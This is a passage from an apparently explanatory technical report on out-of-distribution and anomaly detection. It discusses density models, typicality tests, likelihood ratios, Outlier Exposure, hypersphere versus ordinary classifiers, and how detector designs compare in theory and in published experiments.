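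But the badly wrong model is only better because the anomalies happen to lie on the right. If they came from a Gaussian centred at −2 instead, it would score 7.9%, and the exact density would still score 85.5%. Density is the safer choice for someone who doesn't know on which side the anomalies will appear. The example shows only that information about the anomalies can help more than a better model of the normal data, not that density is useless.

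### House numbers among the photographs

Experiments, rather than the theory, first made researchers doubt density models. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several deep generative models, which learn a distribution from examples, and compared the *likelihood* (the density under the model) of familiar and unfamiliar images. Their main model, Glow, is an invertible network that maps each image to a vector with a Gaussian distribution and computes the image's density with the change-of-coordinates formula.

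Likelihoods are given in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 on new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.389 on house numbers, which were not in its training data. An image has 3,072 colour values, so the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, which means a typical house number had a density some 2^3,300 times that of a typical photograph. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) also gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. Two other kinds of model had the same problem, and averaging five Glow models did not fix it. Images of one constant colour had even higher likelihoods, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

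The mistake also ran in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues traced this to pixel variance. The two datasets have similar average colours, but the house numbers vary 11 to 21% less, depending on the colour channel, so they "sit inside of" CIFAR-10. When Nalisnick and colleagues moved an image's pixels towards grey, its likelihood went up.

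This mistake can occur even with a perfect density model. Suppose, as an idealised example, that each normal input consists of 3,072 independent standard Gaussian numbers, and that anomalies differ only in having a variance of 0.8. The squared length of a normal input then averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78, while that of an anomaly averages about 2,458, with a standard deviation of about 63. The density of the normal data is highest at the origin and falls with length, so practically every anomaly has a higher density than every normal input, and the AUROC is close to 0%.

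Whether the true density of CIFAR-10 behaves this way is disputed. Le Lan and Dinh describe a competing view, on which the distributions of photographs and house numbers don't overlap. A perfect model would then give house numbers zero density, and the failure would come from Glow's estimates. They reply that even slight pixel noise makes the distributions overlap. It does, but overlap alone doesn't give house numbers a higher density than photographs. Nobody knows the true density, so the experiments can't show how much of the failure comes from bad estimates and how much from using density to detect anomalies.

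### Typical inputs and likely inputs

In the idealised example, a detector could catch all the anomalies by flagging inputs with unusually high density. This is the idea behind *typicality*. In high dimensions, nearly all samples from a distribution lie in a *typical set*, where the log-density is close to its average, and the point of highest density can lie far outside this set. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes a test for membership in this set, which accepts an input, or a batch of inputs, if its average log-density is within some tolerance of the expected value. The test rejects inputs that are too likely as well as too unlikely.

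The test succeeded on many of the pairs of image datasets on which plain likelihood had failed. It failed on some pairs, and the result for the same pair could vary drastically between generative models.

An input can be typical in one respect and not in another. For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the log-density depends only on an input's length. A point with every coordinate equal to 1 has exactly the expected length, so a typicality test based on log-density accepts it. But the average of its coordinates is 1, which is about 55 standard deviations from the expected 0. The origin has exactly the expected average, but its length is far too small. Li and colleagues conclude that the choice between such features is arbitrary unless one knows which of them will distinguish the anomalies. Typicality, like density, also depends on the choice of coordinates. If one converts the data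 to a uniform distribution, as Le Lan and Dinh do, every input has exactly the expected log-density and the test accepts them all.

### Why noise teaches a network so little

A perfect density model ranks images in the same order as a discriminator that separates the training images from uniform noise, so another way to look at the house numbers is to ask what that discriminator has to learn. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect that learning to tell some classes of photograph from noise will teach a model much about images of other classes, or even about other kinds of meaningless images.

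A rough calculation supports them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference between adjacent values in a noise image is one third. Each image has thousands of adjacent pairs, so this average almost always falls between 0.32 and 0.35. It is much smaller in most photographs, because neighbouring pixels usually show the same surface. A network that computes this average can separate the two classes almost without error, and further training then does little to teach it what a truck or a bird looks like. Images of house numbers are also smooth, so the network classifies them as normal, and it would classify a plain grey rectangle as normal with even more confidence.

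Uniform noise covers the whole space of images, as the theory requires, but almost none of its samples resemble photographs or plausible anomalies. With unlimited samples this would not matter, since uniform noise would eventually produce every possible image, including those of house numbers. But the chance that all 3,072 values in a noise image fall within one given tenth of the range is 10^−3,072, so no training set will contain a noise image that even roughly resembles a plain grey rectangle.

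### Replacing the noise with a background model

A natural remedy is a reference distribution with the same smoothness as the normal data. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, arrived at one while studying bacteria. They trained a model on short DNA sequences from ten classes discovered before 2011 and tested it on classes discovered after 2016. The model's likelihood had an AUROC of only 62.6%. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which varies widely among bacteria and is a poor guide to whether a class is new. For pictures of clothing, the likelihood mainly followed the number of black background pixels, with a correlation of 0.85.

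They therefore trained a second model, the *background model*, on damaged copies of the normal data. They damaged each copy by changing the value at each position to a different random value with a fixed probability, usually between 10 and 20%. They also penalised large weights in the network, which had a similar effect. The score of an input is its log-likelihood under the original model minus its log-likelihood under the background model. Both models predict a black background about equally well, so the subtraction cancels its contribution and leaves that of the structure the damage destroyed.

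| Normal data | Anomalies | AUROC of the likelihood | AUROC of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 8.9% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 9.5% | 93.0% |
| Known bacteria | Later discoveries | 62.6% | 75.5% |

In this report's terms, these large gains come from changing the reference from uniform noise to lightly damaged normal data. Achieving them still required some anomalies, because Ren and colleagues chose the amount of damage and the weight penalty using different anomalies from those in the final test.

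Both sets of experiments are now dated, as diffusion models have overtaken these generators at producing images. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) criticises the background model for its two extra settings and for relying on both models to capture the background equally well, and proposes a score that needs no additional training. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* that methods trained on perturbed inputs fail on certain anomaly datasets.

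Better generators have not solved the original problem either. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, using its training loss as the anomaly score. It did reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately from noisy versions even though it had not trained on them. Among Glow-like models trained on faces, those that gave new faces a higher likelihood were not reliably better at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

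Ren and colleagues also tried the simpler method that the theory suggests. They replaced the two generative models with one discriminator, trained to separate normal data from the damaged copies. With ideal training, it would rank inputs exactly as the likelihood ratio does. On clothing against digits, it scored 45.5%, slightly worse than guessing, while the ratio scored 99.4%. Its results varied considerably between runs, but far too little to explain the gap. On bacteria it scored 63.5%. Bitterwolf and colleagues, by contrast, found that discriminators and likelihood ratios performed about equally in their experiments, though both did poorly compared with detectors that also use class labels. They warned that the equivalence holds only in the limit of perfect training, which a real network may approach extremely slowly.

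Ren and colleagues suspect that features that detect damage well may not detect other anomalies. Random changes leave isolated wrong pixels, which a network can detect without learning anything about shirts or shoes. A clean handwritten digit, though also an anomaly, has no such pixels. The damaged copies are far closer to the normal data than uniform noise is, but a network can still recognize them by a detail that real anomalies need not share.

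## Can unrelated real data stand in for all anomalies?

Photographs of unrelated things are available online in almost any quantity, and they don't share a telltale flaw like the wrong pixels in damaged copies of normal images. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used such photographs as example anomalies to train detectors. They also tried normal images with added noise, but the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new anomalies.

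Their method, *Outlier Exposure*, adds a term to the training of an existing detector. If L is the loss that the network already minimises on normal data, it now minimises

(average of L over the normal data) + λ · (average of L_OE over the auxiliary outliers).

*Auxiliary outliers* are real data unrelated to the task. L_OE is large when the network treats an auxiliary outlier as normal, and λ is the weight on L_OE. For a task classifier, L_OE penalises confident predictions on outliers. For a density model, it penalises an outlier unless its likelihood is lower than a normal image's by at least a fixed margin.

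For small images, Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs scraped from the web. For larger images they used ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, and for text they used sentences from Wikipedia. They had to keep the test anomalies out of these pools to test whether a detector recognises anomalies it has not trained on. They removed the thousand standard ImageNet classes from ImageNet-22K, but they removed only the images that also appear in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 from 80 Million Tiny Images. Other photographs of trucks, which are a CIFAR-10 class, therefore stayed in the pool.

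The table gives the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability before and after Outlier Exposure, averaged over eight to ten kinds of anomaly.

| Normal data | Auxiliary outliers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Web photographs | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Web photographs | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Web photographs | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 64.9% | 92.2% |
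| Scenery (Places365) | ImageNet-22K | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| Newsgroup posts | Wikipedia sentences | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| Film reviews | Wikipedia sentences | 61.6% | 89.3% |

Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ using separate artificial anomalies, such as noise and images cut into shuffled squares, so they did not tune the method on the test anomalies. Some of the gains carried over to anomalies very unlike the outliers used in training. A network trained to classify house numbers improved at detecting emojis, from 96.4% to 99.8%, after exposure to ordinary photographs. A density model trained on CIFAR-10 had tended to assign higher likelihood to house numbers than to photographs, and its score for telling them apart rose from 15.8% to 75.8%.

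Some failures on near anomalies don't show up in the averages. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies, the AUROC only rose from 75.4% to 75.7%. With scenery as the normal data and 69 unfamiliar kinds of scenery as the anomalies, it rose from 61.5% to 63.1%.

The number of outliers mattered less than their variety. The experiments often used only about 1% of the web photographs, and 50,000 images did almost as well. When the outliers for a CIFAR-10 network came from CIFAR-100 instead, drawing them from 30 classes rather than 10 helped noticeably, but using more than 50 classes barely helped further.

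### A ball or a flat boundary?

An ordinary two-class classifier looks like a poor choice when a few kinds of outlier have to represent all anomalies. Suppose a network computes two features, with normal inputs around (3, 0) and outliers around (−3, 0). A vertical line through 0 separates the two groups perfectly, but a classifier with that boundary also accepts an anomaly at (3, 50), and accepts one at (100, 0) with more confidence than any normal input. A circle around the normal inputs would reject both. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem on two-dimensional toy data, where the outliers lay on only one side of the normal data and the two-class boundary did not enclose the normal data on the other sides.

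*Deep SVDD* is the deep-learning version of the enclosing ball used in support vector data description. The network φ maps each normal training input xᵢ to a vector, and training pulls these vectors towards a fixed centre c by minimising

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖².

An input's distance from c measures how anomalous it is. Training only to minimise this distance on normal data has a useless solution, because a network that maps every input to c has zero loss. Adding a term to the loss that pushes outliers away from c rules this solution out.

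Ruff and colleagues do this with a *hypersphere classifier*. It puts the centre at the origin and takes exp(−‖φ(x)‖²) as the probability that x is normal. The usual loss for a two-class classifier then becomes ‖φ(x)‖² for a normal input and

−log(1 − exp(−‖φ(x)‖²))

for an outlier. At a distance of 0.1 from the centre, a normal input costs 0.01 and an outlier 4.6. At a distance of 2, a normal input costs 4 and an outlier 0.02. Without any outliers, the loss is the same as that of Deep SVDD. In their main experiments, they replaced ‖φ(x)‖² with √(‖φ(x)‖² + 1) − 1, which grows more slowly for distant points and gave better results.

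The ordinary classifier uses the same network but ends with a weighted sum of the features, so it accepts everything on one side of a flat boundary. Comparing the two therefore tests the shape of the boundary. (The ball is only guaranteed to be compact in feature space. Nothing prevents the network from mapping an unfamiliar image close to the centre.)

### Sixty-four photographs

Ruff and colleagues ran the one-vs-rest test on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and on 30 ImageNet classes, with the same outlier pools as earlier work. Each training batch held 128 normal images and 128 outliers, which corresponds to ρ = 1 with the pool as the reference distribution. They compared their results with published ones for Deep SVDD and for a method that predicts which rotations and shifts were applied to an image and treats a poor prediction as a sign of an anomaly.

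| Method | Auxiliary outliers | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | no | 64.8% | – |
| Guessing transformations | no | 90.1% | – |
| Guessing transformations | yes | 95.6% | 85.7% |
| Hypersphere classifier | yes | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| Ordinary classifier | yes | 96.1% | 97.7% |

The ordinary classifier did at least as well as the ball, unlike in the toy example. An earlier study tried almost the same thing, using a loss that gives easy examples less weight, and got only 87.3% on CIFAR-10 and 56.1% on ImageNet. Ruff and colleagues got 95.8% and 97.5% with that loss. They could not explain the difference because the earlier code was not public, but they suspect that the earlier study did not balance normal images and outliers in each batch. If so, balancing the batches mattered far more than the shape of the boundary.

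They then reduced the number of outliers. On ImageNet, 64 random photographs were enough for the ordinary classifier to beat the earlier 85.7%. On CIFAR-10, 128 made it competitive with methods that use no outliers. Training reused each photograph many times, with random changes to its colour and framing. The outliers could even come from a single class. A network trained to tell cars from beavers was competitive at detecting things other than cars, although the test contained no beavers.

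In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with a stronger competitor, which reaches 91.6% on ImageNet without outliers. The classifier needed about 256 outliers to beat it, up from 64 in the earlier comparison, but still very few. They also found that the ball-based method has an advantage with fewer than 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and fewer than about 32 on ImageNet.

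The choice of outlier matters most when there is only one. Liznerski and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find the single most helpful and most harmful outlier for each class. On ten ImageNet classes, the ball averaged 79.3% with the most helpful outliers, and the ordinary classifier averaged 75.5%. With the most harmful ones, the ordinary classifier fell to 26.3%, much worse than guessing. Nobody could choose outliers this way in practice, because the search relied on results on the test anomalies.

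### Why so few might be enough

Ruff and colleagues suggest that a photograph is an unusually informative example because it has structure at many scales, from the overall layout down to surface texture. If so, one photograph of a beaver would give the network many different examples of what a car is not.

They tested this by blurring the outliers, which removes fine detail. With 64 outliers on ImageNet, the AUROC dropped quickly after even slight blurring, and it declined similarly on CIFAR-10 with 128. But they blurred only the outliers, so the network could also learn that sharp images are normal and blurred ones are not. The test anomalies are sharp, so a network that relied on this rule would classify them as normal.

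Liznerski and colleagues avoided this shortcut in one experiment by removing fine detail from all training and test images. With the best single outlier on CIFAR-10, this lowered the ordinary classifier's score from 69.9% to 68.5% and the ball's from 77.7% to 77.5%. The two experiments used different numbers of outliers, so they are not directly comparable. Still, the small effect suggests that much of the earlier drop came from the mismatch between blurred outliers and sharp test images, not from the loss of information.

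The older intuition held up better on handwritten digits (MNIST), which have little fine structure. With handwritten letters as the outliers, the ball beat the ordinary classifier at every level of blurring and with any number of letter classes. Liznerski and colleagues found that the ball did well even with one outlier, while the ordinary classifier needed many. With the full set of letters, they were nearly equal, at 98.2% and 98.4%. Deep SVDD had already reached 97.6% without outliers, which left little room for improvement.

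Ruff and colleagues say they are not claiming that classification against outliers solves anomaly detection in general. They recommend harder tests, such as MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of manufactured objects in which the anomalies are defects.

### Where random photographs do not help

Liznerski and colleagues ran that test with all of ImageNet-22K as outliers. The ball reached about 70% and the ordinary classifier 66%, while a method based on the features of a pretrained network scored around 99%. Adding more photographs made almost no difference. A screw with a damaged thread looks much more like a good screw than like a cat or a truck, so the pool contains almost nothing near it, and nothing in training requires the classifier to put a boundary between the two screws.

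Fine distinctions were generally difficult. The ordinary classifier reached 84.1% with one bird species as normal and the others as anomalies, and 73.3% with one kind of texture as normal. Varied normal data also made the task harder. When nine CIFAR-10 classes were normal and the tenth was anomalous, both classifiers needed more outliers to do well. The small numbers of outliers above therefore apply to a single, fairly uniform normal class, which is an easier case than detecting out-of-distribution inputs to a task classifier with many classes.

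Some fields have no large pool of outliers to draw on. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of translating from a language with few speakers. Another example is listening for faults in industrial machines, where recordings of healthy machines are easy to collect but defects are rare. *AP-OOD* proposes a detector that works without outliers and can use however many are available.

### Near outliers or varied ones?

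The screw example suggests choosing outliers that resemble the normal data, but experiments only partly support this. Hendrycks and colleagues found that making the Wikipedia sentences more like the normal text improved detection significantly, because otherwise the network could rely on superficial cues. When they gave more weight to the outliers that were hardest to reject, detection of the hardest anomalies improved, but detection of noise got slightly worse. In the single-outlier search by Liznerski and colleagues, images with colours similar to the normal ones were more common among the most harmful outliers. A single outlier like this may teach the network to reject colours that normal images have.

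*RODEO* (2025) reports that the success of Outlier Exposure depends strongly on how far the outliers are from the normal data. It proposes outliers that are varied and close to the normal data but still recognisably different from it, and it adapts them to meet these criteria instead of taking them from a fixed dataset. The proposal is for detectors trained to withstand deliberate manipulation, so it may not hold for ordinary ones.

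*AOE* (2026) instead changes what the network learns from each outlier. Outlier Exposure trains a task classifier to give every class the same probability on an outlier, even if the outlier is a wolf and one of the classes is dog. *AOE* lets the network keep some of its preference for dog, and reports consistent improvements. But the advantage over Outlier Exposure may shrink when the outliers have little to do with the normal classes, because the network then has no meaningful preference to keep.

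How well unrelated real data works depends on the anomalies as well as the normal data. Li and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure helped a CIFAR-10 network detect most kinds of new class but not handwritten digits, probably because digits look very different from natural photographs. It also made the network less accurate on familiar classes under changed conditions. For driving, developers often paste unrelated objects into street scenes to serve as outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that each method uses different data for this, and that there is little research on how the choice affects detection.

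A fair test of any choice must also keep the outliers from revealing what the test anomalies look like. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) does this by drawing the outliers from near datasets when the test anomalies are far, and from far datasets when they are near. This is stricter than removing duplicate images because it separates whole groups of datasets.

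### Normal images in the pool

Pools scraped from the web also often contain members of the normal classes, which are expensive to remove by hand. Because the pools come from a different source than the normal data, a network can learn differences in resolution or processing and ignore what the pictures show. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out to correct both faults in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

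The pool in the early CIFAR experiments, 80 Million Tiny Images, was practically impossible to clean by hand. Its creators took it offline in 2020 because it contained racist and sexist labels and offensive pictures. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, they asked other researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), they said that the collection is too large, and its images too small, for people to check reliably by eye. For the same reason, people could not reliably find and remove stray images of cats and trucks.

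In theory, some contamination is harmless. *LoD* (2025) describes a mixed pool as

P_pool = (1 − π) P_normal + π P_anomaly,

where π is the share of real anomalies. If h is the density ratio of the normal data to those anomalies, the ratio to the whole pool is h / ((1 − π)h + π). This increases with h, so an ideal discriminator trained on the mixed pool ranks all inputs in the same order as one trained on a clean pool. With ρ = 1 it even draws the same boundary.

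However, the contrast is weaker. If half the pool is normal, an input with h = 10 gets a 65% probability of being normal instead of 91%, and one with h = 0.1 gets 15% instead of 9%. The classifier therefore needs more data to find the boundary. The argument also assumes that the normal images in the pool are a fair sample of the normal data. If most of them are trucks, the classifier will learn to treat trucks as more anomalous than cats. A real network can also memorise individual mislabelled images, which the formula does not account for.

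Differences in source were not a problem in the CIFAR-10 experiments above, because the outliers and the normal images both came from 80 Million Tiny Images. A factory with its own camera does not have this advantage. To expose the problem, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a benchmark in which a cat counts as normal whichever dataset it comes from. Existing methods did much worse on it, which suggests that they had relied heavily on differences between datasets.

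A mixed pool can also be a deliberate choice. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) recommends collecting unlabelled data while a system is in use, because a pool assembled beforehand may not resemble the anomalies the system will meet. These data are easy to collect, but they always include normal inputs, so the training method has to separate these from the anomalies.

Peng and colleagues use the network itself to sort the pool. They first train it on labelled normal images, then score each picture in the pool by log Σₖ exp(z_k), where z_k are the network's raw outputs. A picture that scores higher than 90% of the labelled images joins the normal data under its predicted class. One that scores below the 30% mark becomes an outlier. They leave out everything in between and repeat the sorting as training goes on, then retrain the network on the last selection.

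With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and Tiny ImageNet as the mixed pool, this method reached an AUROC of 97.5% and an FPR95 of 13.1%, compared with 88.9% and 50.5% for plain Outlier Exposure. Without the group of ignored pictures, its FPR95 rose to 20.5%. In a separate comparison, a network trained without any pool reached an AUROC of 92.9%, so an unsorted pool may be worse than none. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the gain in AUROC was smaller, from 78.5% to 84.5%.

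The sorting is imprecise. When Peng and colleagues set the lower mark, 30% of the labelled normal images fell below it, so many normal pictures in the pool probably still end up as outliers. The AUROC also depends on the marks, and it falls to 74.6% if pictures above the 60% mark join the normal data and those below the 10% mark become outliers. Tiny ImageNet supplies both the pool and one of the six test sets, so part of the average measures how well the detector handles a source it has already seen.

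## How is the detector combined with a network that already classifies the data?

An engineer with a task classifier and a pool of outliers can train a discriminator alongside the classifier, or retrain the classifier so that its own outputs reveal anomalies. Four designs are common, and their training losses look different. Bitterwolf and colleagues showed in 2022 that, with perfect training, all four estimate some combination of the probability that an input is normal and the probability of each class given that the input is normal.

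### Four designs and their losses

With K classes, the task classifier computes raw outputs z₁ to z_K, and softmax turns them into probabilities r₁ to r_K. The classifier's usual loss, the *cross-entropy*, is −log r_y for an image whose correct class is y. This loss is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one.

A *separate discriminator* leaves this network alone. It is a second network, which estimates the probability p̂ that an input is normal by minimising

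−(average of log p̂ over the normal data) − λ · (average of log(1 − p̂) over the outliers).

An outlier that gets p̂ = 0.9 has a loss of 2.3, and one that gets 0.1 has a loss of 0.11. The weight λ plays the same role as the threshold ρ in the theory of density level sets, so a perfect discriminator outputs h/(h + λ), where h is the density of the normal data divided by the density of the outliers.

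A *shared discriminator* is a single network with K + 1 outputs that both classifies images and detects outliers. The first K outputs go through a softmax and learn the classes from labelled normal images. The last output is converted to a probability separately and learns to distinguish normal images from outliers. The two losses act on different outputs, so each task affects the other only through the shared layers.

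The *extra class* design also has K + 1 outputs, but one softmax covers them all. Every outlier gets the label "none of these", and the network minimises

−(average of log r_y over the normal data) − λ · (average of log r_{K+1} over the outliers).

The cat and dog network then gives probabilities for cat, dog and "none of these" that sum to one, so it no longer has to classify an airplane as a cat or a dog. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of this extra class back to 1990. Many object detectors use such a class for the background of an image.

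The *confidence loss* adds no output. It is the version of Outlier Exposure for task classifiers, and it penalises the network unless it gives every class the same probability on an outlier:

−(average of log r_y over the normal data) − λ · (average of (1/K) Σₖ log r_k over the outliers).

With two classes, the loss on an outlier is 0.69 if the network assigns 50% to cat and 50% to dog, and 2.31 if it assigns 99% to dog. At test time, the detector uses the largest softmax probability as its score.

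*Energy-based training* uses information that softmax throws away. If we add 5 to every raw output, the softmax probabilities stay the same, but the *energy*

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(z_k)

falls by 5. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, give an example from a network trained on CIFAR-10. Its largest probability was 1.00 for a familiar photograph and 0.99 for a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Low energy therefore means normal. Without any retraining, scoring by energy instead of softmax cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC only rose from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on textures and house numbers.

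To widen the gap, Liu and colleagues retrain the network with an extra loss. They choose two margins, a and b, with a below b, and add a multiple of

(average of max(0, E − a)² over the normal data) + (average of max(0, b − E)² over the outliers)

to the cross-entropy. Normal images cost nothing extra once their energy is below a, and outliers cost nothing once theirs is above b.

### What perfect training would produce

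Write p for the probability that an input is normal, q₁ to q_K for the class probabilities given that it is normal, and m for the largest of these. Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what each network would output if it had unlimited data and reached the lowest possible loss. They arrived at three scores:

| Name used here | Formula | Design that leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator score | p | Discriminator, energy-based training, extra class |
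| Product score | p · m | Extra class |
| Mixture score | p(m − 1/K) + 1/K | Confidence loss |

The discriminator outputs p directly. The extra class appears twice because its network can produce two different scores. A perfect network gives class k the probability p·q_k and "none of these" the probability 1 − p. One minus the probability of "none of these" is the discriminator score, and the largest probability among the real classes is the product score. A shared discriminator can produce all three scores because it estimates p and the class probabilities separately.

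For the confidence loss, consider everything the network sees in training at one particular input x. A share p of it is normal and has labels distributed as q₁ to q_K. The remaining 1 − p consists of outliers, whose target is 1/K for each class. The expected loss at x is therefore

−Σₖ [p·q_k + (1 − p)/K] log r_k.

The numbers in the square brackets sum to one, so the cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities equal them. This gives r_k = p·q_k + (1 − p)/K. The largest of these is pm + (1 − p)/K, which is the mixture score.

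Energy-based training takes one more step. At a given x, the expected energy loss is

p · max(0, E − a)² + (1 − p) · max(0, b − E)².

If E is below a, raising it lowers the loss, and if E is above b, lowering it does. In between, the derivative is 2p(E − a) − 2(1 − p)(b − E), which is zero at

E = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

With margins of −23 and −5, for instance, an input with p = 0.9 gets an energy of −21.2 and one with p = 0.5 gets −14. (Liu and colleagues print the candidate values for the two margins swapped, which must be a mistake.) Energy falls linearly as p rises, so negative energy ranks inputs in the same order as the discriminator score. The network can reach any energy by adding the same constant to all its raw outputs, which leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so the classification loss doesn't interfere.

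### A fox and an unclear pet

The three scores can disagree. Suppose the cat and dog network receives two photographs. Input A is an ordinary picture of a pet that is hard to identify as a cat or a dog. Input B shows a fox, which looks much more like a dog than a cat.

| Input | p | m | Discriminator score | Product score | Mixture score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unclear pet | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
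| B, fox | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The discriminator and product scores rank the pet as more normal than the fox. The mixture score ranks the fox as more normal, so any threshold on it that accepts the pet also accepts the fox. The order changes because the mixture score subtracts 1/K, here 1/2, from m. The fox's m is only 1.4 times the pet's before the subtraction, but 3.5 times the pet's after it.

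The subtracted term gets smaller as the number of classes grows. With the same p and m, the two inputs tie at 0.55 when K = 10, but the pet again scores higher when K = 100, at 0.541 to 0.514. The choice between the product and mixture scores should therefore matter most for networks with very few classes.

The product score also has a weakness, because its ranking of inputs depends on λ. If the values of p in the table come from training with λ = 1, the density ratios are 9 for the pet and 1.5 for the fox. Training with λ = 0.1 would then give p = 0.99 and p = 0.94, and product scores of 0.59 and 0.80. A small λ moves p close to 1 for both inputs, so the class probabilities determine the ranking. The discriminator score gives the same ranking for any λ.

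The confidence loss also mixes p and m irreversibly. The pet's 0.59 could equally come from an input with p = 0.18 and m = 1, which is probably an outlier but would certainly be a dog if it were normal. In an extreme case from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a network learns to name the country that issued a one-euro coin, but half of its training photographs show the side that is the same for every country. On that side, every country is equally likely, so m = 1/K and the mixture score is 1/K however certain it is that the object is a coin. The outliers are poker chips, for which p = 0, so their mixture score is also 1/K. With 20 countries, both scores are 0.05. The product score can still separate them, because it is 0.05 for the coin and 0 for the chip.

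In theory, the confidence loss does not harm classification, because it shrinks the difference between two classes from q_j − q_k to p(q_j − q_k) but doesn't change which class is most likely. In practice, Li and colleagues found that accuracy under changed conditions fell by more than 10%. *AOE* preserves more of the differences between classes by using the network's own prediction on the outlier as the target, softened by an amount that the network learns during training.

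### The 2022 comparison

Because the theory assumes perfect training, Bitterwolf and colleagues also compared the designs in experiments. They used CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the normal data. For the outliers, they used almost nine million photographs from OpenImages, a general collection, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. All the networks had the same architecture and training schedule, except that energy-based training started from an already trained classifier and ran for a tenth as long.

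The test anomalies for CIFAR-10 were house numbers, classrooms, two kinds of noise, CIFAR-100, web photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, and celebrity faces. For CIFAR-100, the researchers replaced CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 in this list and left out the faces, because CIFAR-100 has "man" and "woman" classes. They used none of these sets for training or tuning. The table gives FPR95, which would be 95% for random guessing.

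| Design and score | CIFAR-10 normal, average | CIFAR-100 images only | House numbers only | CIFAR-100 normal, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, softmax | 53.0% | 60.4% | 47.9% | 67.6% |
| Separate discriminator | 23.5% | 83.8% | 6.2% | 32.5% |
| Shared discriminator alone | 19.6% | 77.5% | 4.7% | 31.9% |
| Shared network, product score | 16.0% | 58.8% | 8.6% | 33.0% |
| Extra class, discriminator score | 18.8% | 72.0% | 2.4% | 31.1% |
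| Extra class, product score | 16.5% | 55.2% | 7.5% | 33.3% |
| Confidence loss | 15.2% | 54.1% | 9.6% | 35.0% |
| Energy-based training | 18.6% | 65.6% | 10.4% | 35.9% |

On average, every design that uses outliers does much better than the plain classifier, and the best ones differ very little. When Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the training five times on CIFAR-10, the confidence loss averaged 15.5%. With the product score, the extra class averaged 16.0% and the shared network 16.3%. The standard deviations between runs were 0.3 to 0.6 points, so this experiment doesn't show which design is best.

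Liu and colleagues retrained networks with energy-based training and with the confidence loss in the same way, using 80 Million Tiny Images as the outliers. Energy-based training had a clearly lower FPR95, with 3.3% against 8.5% on CIFAR-10 and 47.6% against 58.1% on CIFAR-100. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested published networks for both methods, also trained with those outliers, on their own set of anomalies. The confidence loss did slightly better on CIFAR-10 (8.3% against 9.0%), and energy-based training did slightly better on CIFAR-100 (33.0% against 34.9%). The advantage of energy-based training seems to depend on the test anomalies and the details of training.

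The shared discriminator does badly on anomalies that are related to the normal data. It accepted 77.5% of the CIFAR-100 images, while a plain classifier that had never seen an outlier accepted 60.4%. With the roles of the two datasets reversed, it accepted 95.3% of the anomalies, which is no better than guessing. Its average results are still good because it separates house numbers, classrooms and noise from the normal data almost perfectly.

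The discriminator learned its training task, accepting only 0.04% of new OpenImages photographs as CIFAR-10. But a general collection must include many cats and trucks, which are CIFAR-10 classes, so the discriminator probably relies partly on differences between the two sources. Those differences would not help it reject CIFAR-100, which comes from the same source as CIFAR-10. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that even a different method of shrinking the images can let a discriminator reach 100% on its training data and fail on everything else. When the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of both CIFAR sets, the shared discriminator accepted only 24.7% of CIFAR-100 images. That pool also contains more pictures resembling CIFAR-100, so the matching source does not explain all of the improvement.

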